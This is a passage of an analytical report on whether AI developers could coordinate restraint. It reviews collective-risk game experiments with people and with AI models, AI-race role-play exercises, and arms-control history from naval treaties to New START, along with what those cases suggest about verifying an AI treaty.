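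The questions seem to have worked by stopping people from giving up. Most groups fell behind in the early rounds. Failing groups without the questions then sank further and further below the target, while those with them kept trying and typically missed by a little. Persisting helps groups that recover in time, but those that don't will have paid more for nothing.

Wang and colleagues sorted the players into free riders, cooperators and altruists, who gave about 0.8, 2.0 and 3.0 units a round. They concluded that communication works by encouraging people who are already willing to contribute, and that climate negotiators may achieve more by drawing on existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. Free riders dominated the failing groups, but this finding adds little because players were sorted by how much they gave, and a group whose members give little must fail. A group can also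 meet a shared target without its sceptics only if the willing members can pay the sceptics' share, as they could in this game.

In the later rounds, players also answered whether their group "could lose everything" if it missed the target, and 61% said yes. The correct answer was yes for everyone, because the true risk was 50%. The result therefore looks like weak evidence of unusual pessimism, which Wang and colleagues inferred by comparing the 61% with the 50% risk.

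### People who decide for others

Diplomats and chief executives decide on behalf of people who can replace them. To imitate this, Milinski and colleagues divided 18 players into six "countries" of three, each with one representative who decided how to spend the country's combined €120. They ran 15 such groups and compared them with 15 groups of six individuals and 15 groups of 18 individuals. Every group played three games of ten rounds, and the countries could replace their representatives after the first and second games. The target was half of the group's money, and a group that missed it had a 90% risk of losing the rest.

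In the first game, 60% of the groups of six individuals succeeded, compared with 33% of the groups of representatives and 33% of the groups of 18. Six people made the decisions in both the groups of individuals and the groups of representatives. The representatives in this game were picked at random, so voters' preferences could not have influenced the selection. Acting for others while those others watched was enough to make people give less. Milinski and colleagues attribute this to the more competitive frame of mind that psychologists have found in representatives.

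Representatives who won re-election after the first game had given less than those who lost. The difference wasn't significant after the second game, but by then people who had pledged to give little were more common among the winners than in the electorate as a whole. Voters mostly chose candidates like themselves. Players whose own pledges were selfish gave 71% of their votes to selfish candidates, and players whose pledges were fair gave 79% of theirs to fair ones. Of the 42 selfish representatives who won re-election, 34 went on to be selfish in the next game.

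Groups could succeed despite selfish representatives because fair players often paid what the selfish ones withheld. Across all three kinds of group, fair players covered the shortfall in 73 of 135 games, and they did so more often as they gained experience. In the third game, they covered it in 13 of the 15 groups of six, 10 of the groups of representatives and 7 of the groups of 18. Milinski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in success between the three kinds of group by that game.

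Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players extortioners because they consistently gave less than their share, earned more than others and left it in the others' interest to make up the difference. That describes the outcome accurately but doesn't show that the selfish players were using a strategy of extortion. Fair players may have given more because disaster was close, in which case they would have done the same for someone who was merely stingy. Either way, the result resembles the game of chicken, with the fair players giving way.

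### Norms and nested units

Most of these games last less than an hour, which gives habits little time to form. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms and promote cooperation*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) ran a collective-risk dilemma for 30 days to study social norms, meaning shared expectations about what other people do and what they think one ought to do. Higher risk produced stronger norms of giving, and those norms affected how much people gave. Strong norms also held up better when the risk later changed. If the same is true outside the laboratory, cautious practices that developers adopt while they think the danger is high could persist when it later seems lower.

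Success fell steeply between groups of 3 and groups of 11, which raises the question of how restraint could work on a large scale. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize for her work on how communities manage shared resources, argued that large groups need not solve such problems as a single body. People cooperate more readily in small units, where they can talk, watch one another and build trust. If those units are nested in larger ones, their efforts can add up to something a single large body would struggle to achieve. Ostrom called this approach polycentric, meaning it has many centres of decision, and recommended it for climate change instead of waiting for one global treaty.

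Milinski and Marotzke (2022) tested the idea and reached the conclusion that gives their paper its title, *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*. The results on group size also support the approach. Results from the experiment with elected representatives, which also nested small units in a larger one by dividing 18 people into countries of three, are more mixed. In the first game, groups divided into countries were no more successful than groups of 18 individuals. By the third game they appeared to do better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Nesting helped people agree within a country, but it also gave each country a representative who competed with the others.

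Ostrom's idea suits problems in which each unit's contribution helps even if the others do nothing. If a city cuts its emissions, the atmosphere contains less carbon dioxide whatever other cities do. Restraint on AI may work like this for ordinary harms, where each careful company reduces the number of accidents, but not for a disaster that any one developer could cause.

### What small stakes can show

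The small stakes in these experiments are a better reason than the use of students to doubt that the results apply to governments or companies. Participants in the 2026 warning experiment had an average age of 40, and the results of Wang and colleagues held up among volunteers from 33 countries. But nobody in these games could lose anything that mattered. Barrett and Dannenberg gave every player an extra €20 so that no one would lose their own money, and players in the 2025 warning experiment took home about $20 on average, half of which was a fee for turning up.

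Restraint is easier in these experiments than it would be for AI developers. The experimenters announce the size of the loss and, in most of the games, its probability, and players have no reason to doubt them. The computer reports contributions accurately after every round, so nobody can hide a low contribution. AI developers disagree about the danger and would need verification to learn what their rivals were doing. Some groups in the laboratory still fail, which shows that good information and a common interest aren't enough to ensure restraint.

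Other features make restraint harder. The players are anonymous strangers who, unlike real parties, cannot sign contracts, punish cheats or negotiate for months. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how likely a pause on AI is, and they could be too high or too low. Tavoni and colleagues urge caution in extending their results even to climate change, and Hurlstone and colleagues point out that nobody knows which range of tokens would match the uncertainty countries face. Differences between versions of the same game are more informative than the success rates, especially when different teams have found them, as with threshold uncertainty and communication.

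Two differences from AI are more serious. First, players cannot win a decisive lead over one another. A free rider in Milinski's game ends up with a few more euros but cannot use them to take the others' money or set the rules of the next game. Developers who expect the winner to gain lasting power have a stronger motive to defect than any player in these experiments.

Second, the disaster in these experiments is not final. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had five practice rounds before the one that counted, and Milinski's groups of individuals and representatives could learn from each failure. About 40% of those groups covered the shortfall in their first game and 67% in their third. If a disaster with advanced AI were irreversible, the parties would have only one attempt.

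## Experiments with AI agents and role-play

Researchers also run these games with AI models as players, for two purposes. Companies and governments may let AI agents, which act on someone's behalf, negotiate or share out resources where everyone could lose, so it matters how such agents play. Other researchers hope to use the models as substitutes for human participants. These purposes call for different behaviour. An agent that cooperates at any level of risk might serve well when the danger is great, but it would be a poor imitation of people, who rarely reach the target when the risk is low.

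### Equal shares at any risk

In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues reported 3,950 collective-risk games played by five commercial models, each from a different provider and of a kind that a company might deploy in large numbers. In the first set of games, six copies of one model played by the rules of the original student experiment, at eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%. Under those rules, each player had 40 units to draw on over ten rounds, and the group had to contribute a total of 120.

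Four of the five models gave about 20 per player whenever there was any risk, and Grok 4.20 gave far more. At zero risk, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still gave something. The table's first two columns of figures come from the standard instructions, and the last three come from instructions that made the player's own payoff its only goal.

| Model | Given at 0% risk | Groups that reached the target, all risk levels | Own payoff only, 0% risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
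|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group on average | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Giving at zero risk is the most informative result. Players in that game face no risk of loss and the pool returns nothing, so a contribution leaves the giver with less and helps no one, which neither caution nor generosity can explain.

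At 90% risk, every group of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite copies reached the target, and almost every player gave exactly 20. But the model gave the same 20 when there was nothing to protect. A fixed habit of giving an equal share and a careful weighing of the stakes lead to the same play at high risk, so success there among copies of one model cannot show which one produced it.

Success rates also don't measure waste. Grok 4.20's groups always reached the target, but its players kept giving afterwards and ended with an average of 5 of their 40 units. Qwen3-235B's players typically gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the group just short of the target. At any risk below 100%, they would have done better by giving nothing from the start.

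The standard instructions called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target, and included two hints at an equal split. Removing the hints did not reduce any model's giving, and most of the giving at zero risk remained under neutral wording. When the instructions opened by stating that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", giving at zero risk almost disappeared in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and fell sharply in Qwen3-235B, but barely changed in Grok 4.20.

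Even so, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at 10% risk to giving a full share at 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 20 at both levels. At 10% risk, that means choosing a guaranteed 20 over an average of 36. A player who is afraid enough of ending with nothing might make that choice, so this result is less clear-cut than the one at zero risk.

Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether giving 2 every round or giving nothing would earn more. Three models mostly answered correctly and adjusted their answers to the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. A model's answers to questions about a dilemma are therefore a poor predictor of how it will act in one.

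### Scripted partners and mixed groups

A player that responds to incentives should also respond to its partners. In each of another 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted players that always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group. If the others always give 0, the group can't reach the target, and if they always give 4, they reach it alone, so the best choice in both cases is to give nothing. The models played perfectly in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best strategy was to give an equal share.

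This is a harsh standard, since the models weren't told that their partners followed a script and might reasonably have given at first to find out how they would behave. That reason no longer applies once the outcome is settled, yet when their partners gave nothing, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 gave another 12 and 11 units on average after the target had become unreachable. Arithmetic errors may account for some of this, because the models had to add up the pool themselves.

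The models reacted to their partners but hardly to risk. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in giving, and risk explained at most 5%. Risk would explain half of the variation for a player that always chose the best reply.

Mixing models revealed weaknesses that did not appear when each model played only with copies of itself. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target. When one Qwen3-235B player replaced a copy, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini players gave exact equal shares, which left no margin for a partner that gave nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly more than they needed to and still reached the target with the same partner. Generous partners led to free riding instead. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 when it played with five copies of Grok 4.20.

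The way users choose agents may make matters worse. Since the lowest contributor in a group earns most, users who kept whichever agent earned more than the rest of its group would favour low contributors. When Huynh and colleagues simulated this at 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a randomly mixing population of 30, imitation of high earners instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 50% and 90% risk. The winners changed when selection was weak or a candidate model was missing, so these simulations are better evidence that the selection method matters than that any particular model would prevail.

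Other studies have found less cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, free-ride in public goods games. Huynh and colleagues tested non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20, so their results may not carry over to reasoning models. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write strategies for a collective-risk game and let the more profitable strategies spread. Larger groups drifted towards selfish play that left everyone worse off. In the evolutionary models of people, too, cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups.

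### Models that play an AI race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put models in a game about AI development itself. Two companies each choose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe advances a company by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also pays more in that round. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end wins 100, which the two split if they tie. The winner, but not the loser, may then lose everything. The probability of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

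At the 10% risk level, two companies that always choose Unsafe average about 61 each, slightly more than the 59 they would get from always choosing Safe. At 90%, they average about 7. But even at 90%, a company whose rival always chooses Safe has a strong reason to choose Unsafe once. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe round wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing everything, for an average payoff of about 99. Restraint therefore depends on a rival that reciprocates. An evolutionary model that includes such strategies predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at low risk, 98% at medium risk and 2% at high risk.

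Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and people in an earlier experiment averaged 56%. These averages are poor measures of recklessness, since the evolutionary model's own average across the three risk levels is 66%. How each model's choices change with risk is more informative. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk, so not all models show the indifference to risk that Huynh and colleagues found. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which consistently gave an equal share in the collective-risk game, was among the three models that chose Unsafe most, so a model that cooperates in one game may not cooperate in another.

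Instructions also had a large effect on how the models played. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly averse to it, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' risk tolerance, as measured in the study, had almost no relation to how they played. They responded mainly to what their opponent had just done.

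The models were also much more uniform than people. When a program sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, the human players showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Simulations that use copies of one model in place of a population would miss most of that variety.

Pham and colleagues warn that a model can produce plausible moves without understanding the game. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. It is far weaker than the leading models tested in the race, so its errors do not show that they were confused too. A larger limitation for this report is that the disaster harms only the winner, so the game tests whether models gamble with their own prize and leaves out the danger to everyone else.

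### People who delegate their play

People could also use simpler software to commit themselves to a plan. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues found that people who let artificial agents play for them succeeded more often than people who played directly.

Mistakes may be part of the reason. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) modelled groups of six at 90% risk. Direct players could slip in any round, while delegators could err only beforehand, by programming an agent wrongly or picking the wrong ready-made one. If the chance of a slip is 5% a round, a direct player has a 40% chance of at least one slip in ten rounds, while a delegator with the same error rate has only a 5% chance of picking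 the wrong agent. A wrong agent can do damage in every round, but groups that picked ready-made agents still succeeded more often than direct players at error rates up to about 45%, and groups that programmed their own did so up to about 16%.

When error rates exceeded about 18% for ready-made agents and 10% for programmed ones, delegators gave less on average than direct players, but they still succeeded more often until error rates reached the higher limits. A later study by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, again had people program agents for the same game.

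The 2024 model assumes that each person makes errors independently. If many people delegated to the same language model, their errors could coincide, as when nearly all the copies of Qwen3-235B in a group skipped the last round.

### Playing companies and governments

Role-play exercises let players spy, make treaties and start wars, which none of these games allows. They descend from wargames, which, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), Prussians developed in the late eighteenth century to teach military strategy. In one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. They try to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years. A team takes up to two policy actions per turn and divides its research effort, and it can keep either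 secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports that "few" games had an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but gives no exact count. Defection was common even in those games. When a facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, at least one team with large research resources usually chose to cheat. In almost every game, facilitators also offered the team about to deploy its final system a chance to wait for safety reasons, and no team took it.

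Some groups paused earlier, and those pauses often prevented a catastrophe. Teams had the best prospects when they recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and then signed treaties with rigorous verification. Governments usually had to impose cooperation on companies, through nationalization or public-private partnerships. Hurried deals near the end of a game generally failed. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, which often helped but did not guarantee a good outcome.

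In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires a promise that the winner will respect other states' autonomy. In terms of the race models, such a promise reduces the winner's advantage. It is also hard to enforce, because the winner could break it once nobody was strong enough to resist. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, so a team's lead could disappear suddenly.

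The rules build in some of these lessons. Facilitators told teams that cheating would be easier or harder depending on how much effort had gone into verification, so verification was bound to help. The designers also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and had companies race ahead unless governments intervened.

Three of the four people who wrote the study also designed the game, ran it and judged the players' moves. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied more on memory for the rest. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, many of them already working on AI or training to do so. The finding that China's government behaved more consistently than America's therefore reflects how such people imagine China.

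Nobody ran matched games with and without verification either, so the teams that reached agreements may have been the ones most willing to cooperate. The game also has a final turn, after which no one can punish cheating. This may encourage late defections that governments would avoid if they expected to keep dealing with one another.

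## What arms control shows

Unlike the players in Intelligence Rising, governments that limit real weapons have no facilitator to decide whether a cheat has succeeded, and they could lose a war if they misjudge a rival. They have still sometimes agreed to limits. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her broad definition includes demilitarized zones and terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so voluntary limits between rivals are even rarer. The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied (between the world wars, during the Cold War and over Iraq) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

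A list of famous treaties leaves out the negotiations that failed and the arms races that nobody tried to stop, so lessons drawn from it will be too hopeful. They may also be wrong about causes, since a feature of the successes explains little if the failures had it too. Coe and Vaynman therefore compare treaties with similar negotiations that failed.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | How it ended |
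|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and battlecruisers: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Spies and press reports | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: two sites per side, later one | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim agreement on strategic arms (SALT I), 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
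| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and on-site inspections until 2001 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers per side | Satellites, data exchanges, and on-site inspections until 2020 | Expired in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force |
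| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Declarations and international inspectors | Still in force |

### Battleships and aircraft

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new battleships, and each feared both the cost of a race and the chance of losing it. The Washington treaty halted most construction for ten years. It needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard and other governments would hear of it long before it could fight. The British Admiralty told ministers there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but the Admiralty thought they hardly mattered.

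The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies competed by building more of them until the London treaty of 1930 limited the number too. Japan eventually withdrew openly, with two years' notice, after political changes at home. According to Coe and Vaynman, the naval treaties had held down spending on large warships for over a decade.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft and agreed on none. British officials noted "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so the number of warplanes a country had was a poor guide to how many more it could build in a crisis.

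Inspections might have helped. Allied inspectors supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and British and French officials thought this worked. But German crews trained secretly with tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not see them. Britain would not accept similar supervision. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and inspectors would have shown France how little Britain could do to keep its promise of protection.

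Coe and Vaynman describe one untried solution, a ban on manufacturing all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones. Countries would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and spies might have been enough to police the ban. But every country would have lost the economic value of its cars, lorries and tractors.

### Missiles and missile defences

Whether a limit reassures a rival depends partly on whether the weapon is for attack or defence. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) examined how one state's efforts to protect itself can make others less safe, so that they arm as well. He asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is stronger and easy to recognize, states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. If attack is stronger and the weapons look alike,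 even states that want only safety will arm against each other. If the weapons look alike but defence is stronger, each state can match a rival's build-up at lower cost. If attack is stronger but the weapons differ, a state can show that it has no plans to attack by buying only defensive ones.

Each nuclear superpower relied on its offensive weapons to deter attack by threatening retaliation. A defensive shield against missiles could therefore threaten the other side, because it could help its owner strike first and survive the retaliation. The other side would then want more missiles. The ABM Treaty limited such shields to almost nothing, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

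Fear of this spiral was only one motive for arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of negotiation and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) adds that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Some of the restraint that looks like a response to a common danger was therefore ordinary self-interest, and two leading AI powers might have the same motive.

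Coe and Vaynman explain the success of 1972 by comparing it with an earlier failure. The two sides had discussed a similar freeze in 1964 without result, and in between satellites had become good enough to count missile silos without anyone's permission. The comparison isn't clean, however, because in 1964 the United States was far ahead and a freeze would have fixed the Soviet Union in second place. By 1972 the two forces were much closer, so although satellites made the freeze possible to check, parity may be why both sides accepted it.

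Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile. Both sides later fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew without breaking the agreement. As with cruisers in the 1920s, competition moved to what the agreement did not limit.

In 1983, satellites also exposed one clear breach of the ABM Treaty, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in a location the treaty did not allow. The Soviet government defended the radar for six years, then admitted the violation and dismantled it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. It withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller hostile states, and did not cite Russian cheating as a reason.

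The medium-range missiles of the 1980s were harder to monitor because mobile launchers could move them at night. Soviet missiles of this kind threatened Western Europe, and the American missiles deployed in response could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors study American stealth technology and radar.

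In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that some violations could still go undetected, but thought the risk acceptable. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's intentions helps produce such agreements. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign anything, but if political upheaval makes it less sure, a closely monitored deal becomes worth trying. At a meeting with President Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. He signed the treaty three months later. The less intrusive inspections could also explain this outcome, and one treaty isn't enough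 to tell the two explanations apart.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing both the alleged violation and China, which was not bound by the treaty and had built many such missiles. The timing fits the idea that inspections had deterred cheating, but relations between the United States and Russia had also worsened by then.

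In the models of repeated cooperation, a party that catches a cheat responds at once, but here five years passed between the accusation and the withdrawal. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar case only partly supports this complaint, because Washington eventually got the radar dismantled without leaving the treaty.

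In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its opponents want to overturn it. The INF Treaty seems to count against this view, because two hostile states gave up a whole class of modern missiles. Trachtenberg could reply that the Soviet Union was already weakening. Downs and colleagues suspected that this had made the late Cold War treaties easier to keep.

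### When a third power stays outside

New START had the more modest purpose of letting the United States and Russia keep limiting and inspecting each other's long-range forces after an earlier treaty expired in December 2009. The pandemic stopped the inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits.

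New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The Biden administration agreed to the full five in 2021 without conditions. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons the treaty left out. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready. Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reported that its expiry removed all caps on the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century.

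Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. An October 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Садитесь, тройка!*, says the two countries had been left without even tacit understandings. Either the deal had lapsed or it had never amounted to much.

Russia had offered to keep the old limits for one more year if Washington did the same, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Kommersant reports that the United States wasn't interested because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China was enlarging its own.

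President Trump has instead proposed a cap on all three countries' warheads. The Associated Press put China's arsenal at more than 600 operational warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each. A cap proportional to present arsenals would keep China in third place, as the Washington treaty kept Japan behind Britain and the United States. An equal cap at New START's 1,550 would let China more than double its forces while the other two countries' forces did not grow. Either cap would be hard for at least one of the three to accept, even if every warhead could be counted.

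Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin announced no arms control talks when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits or date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

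The United States and Russia did not lack technical skill, since they had decades of practice at checking each other's missiles. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats why adversaries negotiate at all as a prior question to how they can prove compliance without helping each other's spies. An AI agreement between two leading powers would face the same difficulty if a third were catching up.

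### Germs and gas

Comparing the conventions on biological and chemical weapons comes closest to testing what inspections achieve, because each bans a whole class of weapon but only the chemical weapons convention has inspectors.

Negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention feared cheap weapons that could kill on a huge scale. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Other governments suspected violations, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect. They began to grasp the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and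 no serious penalty followed.

Without inspections, a party may also cheat because it assumes that its rival does, even if the rival has unilaterally given up its weapons. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, with no assurance that the Soviet Union would follow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme until he toured American sites in 1991.

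Governments completed the Chemical Weapons Convention shortly after poison gas had killed thousands in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. Its members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague inspects them. By July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, and at first sight this was because of the inspections.

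But states may simply give up weapons they do not value. Nixon had nuclear weapons and little need for biological ones. Gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, and old stockpiles are dangerous to keep. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons in 1990, three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature.

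Differences in compliance among members of the same treaty favour this explanation, because those members face the same checks. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union faced inspections under the biological convention, yet only the Soviet Union is known to have built a huge secret arsenal. Syria's government, which was fighting for survival and had a use for gas, joined the chemical convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of the stocks it declared, but investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on Syrian towns.

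Verification did have a benefit, because inspectors helped outsiders learn about violations. In 2020, international investigators attributed chemical attacks in 2017 to the Syrian air force. A year later, other members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty that came too late for the victims. By contrast, the Soviet germ programme was not subject to international inspection, and the Soviet Union hid most of it for almost two decades.

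The comparison cannot show how the Soviet Union would have behaved under inspection. Biological weapons are also harder to police than chemical weapons, because a small laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample with the equipment used to make vaccines. This is one reason the biological convention still has no inspectorate. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence research and company secrets.

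### How far AI resembles a weapon

People often compare AI with nuclear weapons for different reasons. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) compares the present with the early nuclear age, when, in its view, the world missed a chance to avoid permanent fear. This is a reason to act early, but it leaves open whether anyone could enforce a limit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty need be no harder than verifying nuclear treaties has been. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) rejects the comparison with a weapon and likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which changed whole economies as well as armies.

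The plainest difference between missiles and trained AI models is that models are files and can be copied. An inspector can count missiles and watch a crew cut them up, but nobody can prove that the last copy of a model is gone. A treaty would therefore have to limit the training of new models more than the possession of old ones. Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for similar reasons. They also point out that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred, because one hidden bomb matters more when the rival has none. A single banned AI model could matter as much as that hidden bomb.

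Companies develop AI mainly for civilian use, so interwar aviation may be a better precedent than missiles. The processors that train a commercial model could also train a military one, so a ban on military AI alone would face the same problem that defeated negotiators in the 1920s, the narrow line between civilian and military technology. A limit on all large training runs, civilian or military, would be easier to check, but it would give up some of AI's civilian benefits, as a ban on mechanized vehicles, which nobody tried, would have done.

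Private ownership is not in itself an obstacle to inspection. International inspectors already visit commercial chemical plants. Civilian sites also usually hold fewer state secrets than military bases, though that advantage shrinks as AI companies take on more military work.

Jervis's second question is also hard to answer for AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and an observer who sees only the data centre cannot tell which use its owner intends. A government that trains a powerful model to protect itself therefore cannot easily show that this is its only aim.

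AI also improves while an agreement is in force. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would restrain them less each year. The launcher freeze of 1972 had a similar weakness. An AI treaty would need limits that members could revise quickly, and each revision would reopen the argument about who gains.

The nuclear comparison is strongest for hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Like the plants that make material for nuclear weapons, large data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide from satellites. The INF sensor is also a precedent for a device that detects a violation and little else.

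The chips come from few suppliers, but companies have already bought millions of them, smugglers have moved some across borders, and a government could spread a forbidden project over several ordinary-looking sites. Registering new chips would do little about those already sold, so the comparison with nuclear material weakens each year that nobody keeps a register.

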